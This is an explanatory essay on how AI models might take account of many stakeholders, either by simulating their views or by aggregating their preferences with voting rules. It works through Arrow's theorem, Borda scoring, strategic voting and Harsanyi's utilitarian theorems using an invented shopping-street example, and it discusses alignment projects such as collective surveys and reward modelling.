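# Simulating stakeholders' views and aggregating their preferences in AI moral reasoning

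## What is the difference between simulating people's views and aggregating their preferences?

Simulating stakeholders' views and aggregating their preferences are two ways for an AI model to take account of several people affected by one decision. Simulating means working out, from what the model knows about a person's situation, how that person would probably see the matter. Aggregating means taking each person's preferences as inputs and combining them by a rule, as an election does with ballots. Both ideas are much older than language models. Moral philosophers have long recommended imagining oneself in other people's places, and the mathematical study of voting took shape in 18th-century France with Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda.

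### The terms

A *stakeholder* is a person or group that a decision affects, though business writers often use the word more narrowly, for parties with money at risk. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for giving society control over how companies build AI, uses the word for all affected actors, which often means the public at large. Under this wider definition, many stakeholders know little about the subject, so Bachmann and colleagues expect that they would need to deliberate before stating a view, or that a regulator or advocacy group would have to speak for them. Some groups may also deserve more weight than others, and Bachmann and colleagues want that question settled democratically too.

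A person has a *preference* when they favour one option over another. Someone who can compare all the options can rank them. A ranking shows only the order of the options, so someone who slightly favours the top option can have the same ranking as someone who desperately needs it. *Utility* is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a person, or how strongly they prefer it.

Unlike rankings, utilities can be added together, but the sum makes sense only if everyone's utilities measure the same thing on the same scale. A claim that one person gains or loses more than another is called an *interpersonal comparison*. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whose work launched the modern theory of collective choice, held that such comparison "has no meaning". His fellow economist Amartya Sen replied that anyone who ranks policies by how good they are for society may need exactly this information.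 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the dispute, which matters in practice because some ways of combining preferences need only rankings, while others need comparable utilities.

*Aggregation* means combining many people's preferences or judgments into one result by a stated rule, and *social choice theory* is the field that studies such rules. In the simplest case, *n* people vote between two options, with a vote for one counted as 1 and a vote for the other as −1. Majority rule adds up the votes. The first option wins if the sum is positive, the second wins if it is negative, and a sum of zero is a tie. Weighted majority rule multiplies each vote by a weight before adding. Dictatorship follows the vote of one person, chosen in advance, and ignores the rest. All three are aggregation rules, so the fact that a decision followed such a rule is not a reason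 to favor it. Even with only three voters, there are eight possible patterns of votes, and a rule can assign either option or a tie to each pattern, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. Somebody has to pick one. With three or more options, even majority voting can produce a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

*Simulation* means predicting or imagining a stakeholder's likely view without asking them. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes an ambitious form called virtual bargaining, in which AI systems approximate the agreements that the affected parties would reach if they could all sit down together. The system models each party using their known interests and values, fills the gaps with reasonable assumptions, and then runs a negotiation among the models. Virtual bargaining is useful because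 bringing all the stakeholders together is seldom feasible, and a rough imitation may be good enough when the stakes are low.

### Two choices, four combinations

Simulating people's views is a way to obtain them without asking. Aggregating by a rule is a way to combine views once one has them, rather than using judgment to weigh the considerations case by case with no formula set beforehand. A model can therefore do both. In virtual bargaining, as Levine and colleagues describe it, the negotiation among imagined parties can be as simple as choosing whatever gives the largest total benefit. It can also be elaborate, with each imagined party reasoning about what the others think and what it would get by walking away. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) makes a similar distinction for training AI models, treating the question of which humans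 should give input, and in what form, separately from the question of how to aggregate it.

Existing projects differ in how they use simulation and aggregation. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) gave 12 openly available models moral scenarios with two possible verdicts. In one prompt, "stakeholder analysis", they told the model to consider how each action would affect the people involved. The model had to imagine those people, and it received no formula for weighing one person's loss against another's gain.

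OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed real people instead of simulating their views. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four candidate answers to each of a series of contentious prompts. Researchers compared the rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and turned the disagreements into proposed changes. Internal reviewers then used their judgment to adopt some proposals, postpone others and set others aside. They weighed the participants' preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that the survey could not reveal, such as mass political manipulation.

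*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, used a rule to combine people's rankings. It had 982 people, 685 of them from the original survey, rank three answers per prompt. For each prompt, the team averaged each answer's position across everyone who had ranked it, then ordered the answers by their averages. Anyone with the data can repeat the calculation and get the same order. That doesn't make it the only right order, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that different aggregation choices lead to different scores.

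| | Combine by judgment | Combine by a rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Imagine the views** | A model considers how each action would affect each person, then gives a verdict (Chakraborty and colleagues) | A system models each party and picks the option with the largest total benefit (Levine and colleagues) |
| **Ask for the views** | Company reviewers adopt, postpone or set aside proposals that came out of a survey (OpenAI) | Researchers average the positions that people gave to each answer (Hitzig and colleagues) |

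Judgment and rules are less distinct than the table suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an aggregation rule in the formal theory is a mapping from individual inputs to collective outputs, whatever instructions produce it. A model that weighs views by judgment also turns inputs into outputs, so Bachmann and colleagues propose analysing whole AI systems as if they were voting rules. But judgment doesn't come with a statement of the mapping that people could inspect and object to before the decision.

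Models still weight stakeholders' interests when no one specifies the weights. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a study of AI advice to businesses, asks models to rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight deliberately generic decisions, including cost reduction and moving a facility. The prompt tells the model that every claim is legitimate and doesn't indicate which should come first, so any consistent order in the answers comes from the model. The study also examines how alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as people intend, changes which stakeholder ranks first and how unequal the priorities are.

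### Where an AI model meets the choice

The difference between simulating views and aggregating preferences most often comes up when a model answers a single question. The model has a message from only one user, so it can usually only imagine the views of everyone else with a stake. It may not fully know who the user is, either. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have, recommends imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message. Because a model gives similar replies to similar messages, each reply is more like a policy than an individual choice. If the message asks which household chemicals are dangerous together, most of the 1,000 users are probably curious or worried about safety, the information is easy to find, and an answer does little harm. A request for step-by-step instructions for making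 dangerous gases calls for more hesitation.

After imagining the people who might send a message, Claude weighs how severe and likely the harm is, whether the people involved consent, and how vulnerable they are, rather than following the majority. No formula fixes how much each factor counts. Anthropic writes that some tasks are so risky that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt others, while other tasks are fine even if most senders mean ill, because they could do so little damage.

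Developers make the choice during training, perhaps without noticing. Usually, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers use many of these picks to train a *reward model*, a program that scores answers, and then adjust the language model towards answers that score well. Where people agree, the score estimates something they share. Where they disagree because their values differ, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that reward modelling "becomes a form of preference aggregation". One score then has to stand in for conflicting judgments, and the training objective determines how they are combined.

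Training a reward model begins with people comparing answers, and their choices are then aggregated. But the reward model soon has to score new answers to new prompts, on behalf of users who were never asked. Halpern and colleagues count this need to generalise among the features that set AI training apart from ordinary voting. The reward model is then using a few real choices to predict a very large number of preferences without asking the people who hold them, which is simulation by the definition above.

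The choice between simulating views and aggregating preferences also arises when institutions use models for advice. The British government has built a tool named Consult to analyze public responses to official consultations. According to DSIT's *Consult*, a record from the science and technology department, the tool extracts patterns and topics from the responses and presents them in dashboards for policy makers. Horton (2025), in *Government-Built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days*, reports that officials used it on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry, and that it sorted thousands of free-text replies into themes in around two hours. Demand exceeds capacity, and the government's notice *Consult* (2026) gives 2027 as the date for a rollout across all departments. The views come from real people rather than a simulation, and officials still use their own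 judgment to decide. But the software has already done some of the aggregating by grouping replies it classifies as making the same point.

### A street and three groups

Suppose a city asks a model what to do with a shopping street. It can keep the street open to cars (K), add a bus lane (B) or pedestrianise it (P). Three groups have a stake:

| Group | Share of people | Ranking | Utility of K | Utility of B | Utility of P |
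|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeepers | 40% | K, B, P | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Commuters | 35% | B, P, K | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Residents | 25% | P, K, B | 2 | 0 | 10 |

The case is invented and simpler than any real street. The members of each group agree with one another, and all the utilities are on a common scale from 0 to 10. The case leaves out delivery drivers and the people on the next street, who might end up with the traffic. This example assumes the figures accurately reflect what the people in each group want, whether or not the model has access to the figures.

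Commuters rank the bus lane one place above pedestrianisation, with a utility gap of one point. Residents also rank pedestrianisation one place above keeping the cars, but with a gap of eight points. A ballot that records only order doesn't show this difference in strength.

Suppose the city gives a simulating model only the three options and the names of the groups. The model might first simulate a shopkeeper who worries about deliveries and about customers who come by car, a commuter stuck in a bus behind a line of traffic, and a resident who would like to sleep with the window open. It would then infer what each group wants. It would probably get the shopkeepers' first choice right, but the residents are harder. They would rather keep the cars than have the buses, perhaps because they expect engines under their windows until midnight. The model could easily predict P, B, K instead, because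 people who want the cars gone might seem likely to accept a bus lane as second best. Even if it predicted the order correctly, it would still have to infer that the residents' first choice is worth 10 to them and their second only 2.

An aggregating model would first need data on who may take part, which options are on the ballot, and whether people should rank the options or score them. It also needs a rule for combining the ballots, preferably one that the city chooses before anybody can see which option it favours. It doesn't use the reasons behind a ballot, so it avoids the guesswork about residents and buses. But those reasons sometimes point to a better option than any on the list. If the residents object only to night-time noise, a bus lane that closes at ten might suit them well enough, and counting ballots over K, B and P won't reveal that option.

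Either model could also switch to the other's method partway through. The simulating model might write down the rankings it imagines and count them as votes, while the aggregating model might collect real ballots, read the comments in the margins, and then weigh everything by judgment.

### Three tests

Whichever route the city's model takes, there are three things to check.

Accuracy is a greater concern when a model imagines people's views than when people are asked for them. Only a comparison with real people can show how well a model represents a group's views when a prompt tells it to answer as a member. But asking people doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Participants in the OpenAI survey had to be able to read English, and they responded to prompts that the company had selected, so their answers may differ from those of the wider public that uses the models.

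Whoever combines people's input should be able to justify the rule or weighing they use with reasons that do not depend on liking the result. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes a demanding standard, that the goals and standards of AI systems be justified to each stakeholder on grounds that none of them can reasonably reject. A more modest defence might show only that the method treats everyone's input alike. A city that counted each shopkeeper's input twice would fail this test unless it could justify the extra weight.

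*Do the people concerned have a say?* Where people use AI systems to exercise power over others, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls for standards that are legitimate as well as fair. Collecting opinions at the outset may not be enough to make them legitimate. OpenAI did not check with participants whether its final proposals reflected what they meant, and it lists legitimacy among the concerns about its process. Even if the city had every number in the table above right and applied a rule that all three groups would accept, the shopkeepers could still object that nobody had asked them.

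## What can a voting rule do with people's rankings, and what can it not do?

Choosing a voting rule is easy when a group has only two options. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule that works for every possible set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds to extra support, so that one changed vote can break a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this among the main formal arguments for majority rule. But the shopping street has three options, so sensible rules can pick different winners.

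### Three rules on one street

Of every 100 people in the example, 40 are shopkeepers, who rank cars (K) first, the bus lane (B) second and pedestrians (P) third. The 35 commuters rank the options B, P, K, and the 25 residents rank them P, K, B.

*Plurality* counts only first choices. K wins with 40 votes, ahead of B with 35 and P with 25, even though 60 of the 100 people would rather pedestrianise the street than keep the cars.

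*Borda scoring* gives each option points based on its position in a ranking. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0.

| | K | B | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 shopkeepers | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| 35 commuters | 0 | 70 | 35 |
| 25 residents | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 105 | 110 | 85 |

Now B wins. Averaging the positions people give each option, as the CoVal team did, produces the same order as Borda scoring. Ordinary preference training also implicitly uses a version of the Borda rule.

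*Pairwise majority* compares the options two at a time. K beats B by 65 to 35, because the residents side with the shopkeepers. B beats P by 75 to 25, and P beats K by 60 to 40. The majorities form a cycle in which every option loses to another, so no option wins.

A council could break the cycle by holding two votes in a row, but the order of the votes would then decide the result, because the option left out of the first vote always wins. If K faces B first, K wins and then loses to P. If B faces P first, B wins and then loses to K. If P faces K first, P wins and then loses to B.

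How often cycles occur depends on how people's rankings are distributed. If every combination of rankings were equally likely, a large electorate would probably produce a cycle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer.

### Arrow's theorem

One might hope that a cleverer rule would avoid all this. Kenneth Arrow turned the question around, starting with a few modest demands and asking which rules could meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions in their modern form:

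- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule must produce a result whatever rankings people hold. Three people ranking three options, with ties allowed, can produce 13³ = 2,197 combinations, and the rule has to handle them all.
- *Social ordering*: the result must be a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group's ranking must agree.
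- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: of all people's preferences, only those between two options may affect how the group ranks those two.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there must be nobody whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that with more than two options, no rule meets all five.

Pairwise majority meets every condition except social ordering. Borda scoring always produces a ranking, but it breaks independence. Suppose the residents instead ranked the options K, P, B. K would then lead B by 130 points to 110 instead of trailing it, even though nobody had changed their mind about K against B. Plurality breaks independence too. If six shopkeepers moved P to the top of their lists, K would drop to 34 first choices, behind B's 35, though all six would still prefer K to B.

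Independence is the least intuitive of the conditions. Mapping Ignorance's *Voting theory* (2021) defends it by arguing that whoever sets the agenda could otherwise steer the result by adding or deleting options. In the street example, K wins under Borda scoring if the city offers only K and B, but B wins if the city adds P, even though P finishes last. A model that drafts the list of options and then counts the rankings would have the same power.

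The political theorist Gerry Mackie objects that the condition also excludes relevant information. In the 2000 American presidential election, it would make the group's ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush independent of what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was also running. Mackie has a point, since a voter who ranks another candidate between two rivals may have a stronger preference between them than a voter who ranks them next to each other. But rankings give only a rough sign of how strong a preference is, and a rule that relies on that sign remains open to agenda-setting.

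### How the proof works

Arrow's theorem generalises the cycle on the street. *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) proves it by showing that every non-dictatorial rule that meets the other conditions produces a cycle for some set of rankings.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each rank K, B and P without ties. By independence, the group's ranking of K against B can depend only on which of them prefer K to B. If all three agree, weak Pareto requires the group's ranking to match theirs. Otherwise they split two to one, and the rule must adopt the preference of either the pair or the third person.

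When Ann disagrees with both Ben and Cara, the rule must side with her on every pair of options or on none. Suppose Ann ranks B last, while Ben and Cara rank it first. If the group ranking placed B below K but above P, a cycle would appear whenever all three people preferred P to K. If it placed B below P but above K, a cycle would appear whenever they all preferred K to P. The rule can't avoid these cycles by moving B, because independence requires B's position relative to K and to P to stay the same when only people's preferences between K and P change. So the rule must side with Ann on both pairs that include B or on neither, and the same argument extends to the pair K and P.

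That leaves three yes-or-no settings: whether Ann wins when she stands alone, whether Ben does, and whether Cara does. So there are only eight possible rules.

| Who wins when alone | Number of rules | What the rule amounts to | Can it cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | Majority rule | Yes |
| One person | 3 | Dictatorship by that person | No |
| Two people | 3 | The remaining person always loses, unless everyone agrees | Yes |
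| All three | 1 | Minority rule | Yes |

If Ann, Ben and Cara have the street's three rankings, majority rule produces a cycle, and minority rule produces the reverse cycle. The rule under which Ann always loses produces a cycle when Ann ranks the options P, B, K, Ben ranks them B, P, K, and Cara ranks them P, K, B. All three prefer P to K, so the group must as well. But Ann prefers B to K and Cara disagrees, so the group must prefer K to B. Ann also prefers P to B and Ben disagrees, so the group must prefer B to P, which completes the cycle. Since all of these rules can produce cycles, only the dictatorships are left.

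For larger groups, D'Antoni looks for a set of people who can decide between two options against everyone else's wishes, but who would lose that power if any member left. If the set has several members, D'Antoni splits it into two blocks. Neither block can win alone, so the people outside each block can outvote it. Assigning the street's three rankings to the two blocks and the rest of the group then produces the cycle again. If the set has only one member, either that person is a dictator or a different contradiction follows.

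### When preferences line up

The theorem assumes that people might rank the options in any order, but their actual rankings are often more limited. Preferences are *single-peaked* when the options can be put in a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, pairwise majority voting never cycles, and the favourite of the voter in the middle wins.

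If the street options are ordered K, B, P, from most to least room for cars, the shopkeepers' and commuters' rankings fit this pattern, but the residents' ranking doesn't because they like B, the middle option, least.

This makes one of the errors imagined earlier more serious. A model might wrongly guess that the residents' ranking is P, B, K. B would then beat K by 60 to 40 and P by 75 to 25, and it would look like an obvious compromise even though it is the option the residents like least. A wrong guess about one group can therefore make a divided population look as though it has a clear answer.

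Discussion may align real people's preferences. Comparisons of rankings before and after deliberative opinion polls, in which participants discuss an issue, are consistent with this, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls for more evidence. When people change their rankings after hearing one another, the new rankings are still their own.

### Strategic voting

So far everyone has voted honestly. Suppose the city announces that it will use Borda scoring, and the residents expect B to beat K by 110 points to 105. They prefer K to B, so they have a reason to submit K, P, B instead of their true ranking. Each resident who does so adds a point to K, so K wins if six of them do it.

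Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that this weakness is general. If a rule accepts all possible rankings, always produces a single winner, and allows at least three options to win, then either it is a dictatorship or somebody can sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

Voters who have an opportunity to manipulate a vote won't always use it. They need to know a good deal about other people's ballots, and under some rules finding a useful lie can be a very hard computation. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees also argue that some strategic voting is harmless. Under plurality, the street's commuters could vote for P to stop K from winning. They would be backing a compromise they really prefer to K, much like Nader supporters who voted for Gore.

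When a model supplies the rankings itself and honestly reports its best guesses, the usual motive for false ballots disappears, because a simulated resident gains nothing from one. But the result is just as sensitive to wrong rankings. Six ballots with P and K in the wrong order change the Borda winner whether the residents lied or the model guessed badly.

Simulation also removes a safeguard against manipulation, which is that real voters rarely know how everyone else will vote. When a model generates every ballot, it would be easy for the model or its operator to work out which few rankings to change to get a particular outcome. Residents could also try to influence the simulation, for instance by exaggerating in public comments that they expect the model to process. A sensible precaution is to run the rule again with slightly different rankings and report whether the winner changes.

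### Reasons that contradict the verdict

People often disagree about reasons as well as options, and voting on reasons creates another problem. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is legally liable if and only if a contract forbade a certain action and the defendant did it.

| | Did the contract forbid it? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
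|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not, because most judges accept each of the two conditions for liability and most reject liability. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem for courts in 1986. Philip Pettit later named it the *discursive dilemma*, since it can arise for any group that votes on connected claims. In 2002 Christian List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They showed that no rule can accept every consistent set of individual judgments, always return a complete and consistent set, treat everyone alike, and decide every claim by the same method, using only people's views on that claim.

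The court can vote on the two reasons and deduce that the defendant is liable, although two of the three judges disagree. Or it can vote on liability alone and find for the defendant, leaving the reasons undecided. Voting on the reasons also lets judges vote strategically. Judge 2, for example, could block liability by falsely denying that the defendant did it. Another method picks the consistent set of answers that differs least in total from the judges' own answers, but here the three judges' sets tie.

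A model that gives reasons as well as verdicts faces the same choice. If it polls stakeholders, real or simulated, on each consideration and on the decision, and then reports the majority view of each, its conclusion may contradict its argument. It could poll them only on the considerations and derive the verdict from the results, but then it should disclose that most stakeholders may reject that verdict. If it polls them only on the verdict, it shouldn't present a set of popular reasons as the basis for it. It could also report the full line of reasoning each stakeholder accepts, which would at least show readers where the stakeholders disagree.

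### What rankings leave out

In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Amartya Sen (1999) traces Arrow's result to a shortage of information. He recounts that economists in the utilitarian tradition used to compare one person's gains with another's losses, until Lionel Robbins persuaded many of them in the 1930s that such comparisons had no scientific basis, since "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Those economists were left with each person's ranking, which is roughly what a ballot contains.

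The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of what rankings leave out. Peter is very rich, Paul is desperately poor, and someone proposes moving a little of Peter's money to Paul. Paul is in favour and Peter is against. If their fortunes were swapped, the same proposal would take money from a poor Peter to enrich a wealthy Paul, but Paul would still be in favour and Peter against. A method that uses only the pattern of preferences must treat the two cases alike.

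Sen proved that the impossibility remains even when we know how strongly each person feels, measured on their own scale, unless the scales can be compared between people. Two kinds of comparison are useful. One is a *level comparison*, which ranks who is better off than whom. The two versions of Peter and Paul differ in this ranking. In the street example, the worst-off group is the commuters under K, with a utility of 0, the residents under B, also with 0, and the shopkeepers under P, with 2. A rule that protects the worst-off would therefore choose P.

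A *unit comparison* measures one person's gain against another's loss. Moving from K to B gives each commuter 7 points, while each shopkeeper loses 4 and each resident loses 2. A simple majority chooses K by 65 to 35. If each vote counts in proportion to what the voter stands to gain or lose, B wins by 245 to 210. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that, in a choice between two options, weighting votes this way produces the greatest total utility. Whether the greatest total is the right aim is a separate moral question.

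People can also grade options instead of ranking them. If the street's utilities serve as grades out of 10, the middle grade among the 100 people is 2 for K, 4 for B and 6 for P, so P wins. When the number of voters is odd, choosing the option with the highest middle grade meets versions of all Arrow's conditions adapted to graded ballots. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem does not cover grading. But the grades must mean the same thing to everyone. If shopkeepers grade harshly and residents grade generously, we again face the problem of comparing one person's utilities with another's.

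A model can easily give every stakeholder a number on what looks like a common scale. When it writes "10" for the residents, it implicitly makes an interpersonal comparison. The numbers avoid the limits of Arrow's theorem only if they track real differences between people.

### Should preferences be taken as given?

All these methods take people's preferences as given. Arrow thought that the only basis for refusing to follow a unanimous preference was "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". He also allowed a person's ranking to reflect their values and their views about society, not just selfish tastes. There are still several reasons to doubt that preferences should be taken as given.

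Some preferences are *adaptive*, meaning people have lowered their hopes to fit what they expect to get. If one person is content with cheap food and another only with caviar, it seems unfair to treat them as equally well off when each gets what they want. One reply is to measure resources, or what people are able to do and be, instead of satisfaction. This protects people who have learned to ask for little, but then someone else has to decide what makes their lives go well.

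Other preferences rest on mistakes. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. They can't both be right about the odds, so their agreement is a poor reason to let them fight. One could correct their beliefs and keep their underlying wishes. If the men are there to hear the correction, they can then decide for themselves. A model that instead predicts what they would want if they knew better is simulating them again.

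Preferences can also be malicious or just meddlesome. In an example of Sen's, a man called Prude would most like nobody to read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but would rather read it himself than let a man called Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides about his own reading, Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, and respecting that agreement completes a cycle. Sen concluded that even a unanimous preference may have to give way to personal rights. Some critics reply that he misdescribed rights, and others that the conflict disappears if people's preferences are tolerant. A city could avoid much of the problem by keeping some matters off the ballot, such as what people read at home, but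 it would then have to justify those limits on grounds other than the vote.

Finally, Arrow's framework starts with a fixed list of people, so someone has to decide whose preferences count. Suppose that closing the shopping street would push traffic onto the next one, where 30 people live for every 100 already counted, and that all of them rank the options in the order K, B, P. With their votes included, K beats B by 95 to 35 and P by 70 to 60, so there is no longer a cycle and the shopping street stays open to cars.

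Even a vote on who counts would need its own list of voters. Weighting votes by what people stand to gain or lose eases the problem, because the city can include everyone who might be affected without giving much influence to people who are barely affected. But to set the weights, the city must compare how much a quiet night matters to one person with how much a shorter bus ride matters to another.

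## Does imagining oneself in everyone's place amount to adding up their welfare?

Someone could compare a quiet night with a shorter bus ride by imagining being each of the people concerned. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), the Scottish philosopher Adam Smith modelled moral judgement on an impartial but sympathetic spectator. This spectator cares about everyone involved in a dispute but takes no side, while the people in it tend to see it from their own side, often emotionally.

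The economist John Harsanyi turned this idea into a mathematical argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total or average welfare. He acknowledges his debt to Smith in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). If the argument works, a model that properly imagines being everyone has already added up their views, so it has no further choice to make about how to combine them.

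### Taking on other people's tastes

Smith's idea leaves open how the spectator should weigh one person's loss against another's gain. In *Utilitarianism and beyond*, the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare proposes that I should do for each affected person what I would wish done for me in exactly that person's situation. When a decision affects several people, I imagine occupying all their situations in random order, an idea Hare takes from the philosopher C. I. Lewis.

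A person's situation includes their desires. So a councillor who loves cycling has to imagine wanting what a shopkeeper on the street wants, not just owning the shop while still loving cycling. Her own tastes count only if the plan affects her too, and then only as one person's among many. Hare treats ideals as a kind of desire, so a fanatic who makes the decision can't give his own cause extra weight.

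Hare adds that the desires that matter are the ones people would have if they were fully informed and unconfused. The councillor therefore has to correct people's desires as well as imagine them, and she may get the corrections wrong.

Hare then moves quickly to utilitarianism. If equal interests get equal weight, a benefit to one person seems to matter as much as an equal benefit to anyone else, so we should aim for the largest total. But someone could treat everyone alike and still give priority to whoever is badly off. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) argues that Hare and earlier utilitarians took adding up welfare for granted, and that Harsanyi was the first to give compelling arguments for it.

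### The impartial observer theorem

Harsanyi imagines a millionaire who prefers capitalism because he is rich under it and would be a badly paid official under socialism. This may be a reasonable personal preference, but nobody would call it a moral judgement. For Harsanyi, the choice would be a moral judgement if the man made it as though he had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place.

The argument relies on *expected utility theory*, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived from axioms in the 1940s. The theory assumes that a person can compare any two gambles, and that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C. It also assumes that mixing the same chance of a third gamble into two others doesn't change which of the two the person prefers, and that no outcome is so good or so bad that even the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else. Anyone who meets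 these conditions chooses as if each outcome had a utility and each gamble were worth its *expected utility*, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Choices between gambles also reveal the utilities. On the shopping street, the shopkeepers' utilities are 8 for keeping the cars (K), 4 for the bus lane (B) and 2 for pedestrianising (P). If these are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, a shopkeeper is indifferent between the bus lane for certain and a gamble with a ⅓ chance of K and a ⅔ chance of P, because ⅓ × 8 + ⅔ × 2 = 4.

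The observer must also compare being one person with being another. An *extended preference* ranks combinations of a situation and a person. For example, it might rank being a resident with a resident's tastes on a pedestrianised street above being a shopkeeper with a shopkeeper's tastes on a street full of cars. In *Extending the Original Position* (Hammond, 2013), a cricket enthusiast and a baseball fanatic are going to a match together. To choose the sport, the observer must compare being the cricket enthusiast at a baseball game with being the baseball fanatic at a cricket match.

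Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, identifies four premises:

- *Expected utility*: the observer's extended preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory.
- *Equal chance*: one option is morally at least as good as another exactly when the observer, with an equal chance of being anyone, likes it at least as much.
- *Acceptance*: when the observer compares two options from the position of the same person, the observer ranks them as that person does.
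- *Uniformity*: all observers have the same extended preferences. Harsanyi did not state this as a separate axiom, but Mongin shows that the conclusion needs it.

Suppose there are *n* people, and write (*x*, *j*) for being person *j* under option *x*. The proof has five steps:

1. For each option *x*, construct a lottery that gives the observer a 1/*n* chance of being each person under *x*.
2. By expected utility, the observer has a utility function *v*, and the lottery is worth (1/*n*) × [*v*(*x*, 1) + … + *v*(*x*, *n*)].
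3. By acceptance, *v*(*x*, *j*) orders the options for person *j* exactly as *j* does. It is therefore a utility function for *j*, which we can write as *u*ⱼ(*x*).
4. By equal chance, the moral ranking of the options matches the observer's ranking of the lotteries. So the moral value of *x* is (1/*n*) × [*u*₁(*x*) + … + *u*ₙ(*x*)], which is average utility.
5. By uniformity, every observer has the same *v*, so they all reach the same moral ranking.

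Someone with an equal chance of being anyone on the shopping street has a 40% chance of being a shopkeeper, a 35% chance of being a commuter and a 25% chance of being a resident.

| | K | B | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeepers (40%) | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Commuters (35%) | 0 | 2.45 | 2.1 |
| Residents (25%) | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Average utility | 3.7 | 4.05 | 5.4 |

P wins, although it came last under both plurality and Borda scoring. The observer takes into account how strongly the residents want it, which the ballots did not record.

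### A theorem without an observer

Harsanyi's separate *aggregation theorem* also arrives at a sum, but it doesn't require anyone to imagine being someone else. It uses one ranking of gambles for each person, by how good they are for that person, and another by how good they are overall. The theorem assumes that all these rankings obey expected utility theory (Greaves, 2017, *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*). It also assumes *ex ante Pareto*, which means that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. These premises imply that the overall ranking orders gambles by a sum of individual utilities, measured on suitably chosen scales.

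Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Consider two gambles on a coin toss:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Gamble 2 | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

In both gambles, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. By ex ante Pareto, the gambles are equally good. Let *M* be the overall value of an outcome, and set it to zero when both get coconuts. Expected utility theory then gives:

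½ *M*(apple, strawberry) + ½ × 0 = ½ *M*(apple, coconut) + ½ *M*(coconut, strawberry)

Doubling both sides makes the value of pleasing both people equal to the value of pleasing Ann alone plus the value of pleasing Bob alone. By ex ante Pareto, each of those two values is that person's own utility multiplied by some weight.

Someone who cares about equality may object to treating the gambles as equally good, because in gamble 1 Ann and Bob either both do well or both do badly, while in gamble 2 one of them always does worse than the other. Greaves accepts that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject ex ante Pareto.

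The aggregation theorem doesn't need extended preferences, acceptance or equal chances, so a city could apply it to utilities that people report, without simulating anybody. But the theorem doesn't require Ann's weight to equal Bob's. To make the weights equal, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which swapping people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. The principle makes sense only if we can compare Ann's level with Bob's.

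### Whose scale?

Suppose the shopkeepers' utilities should have been twice as large, at 16 for K, 8 for B and 4 for P. The averages become 6.9 for K, 5.65 for B and 6.2 for P, so the cars stay.

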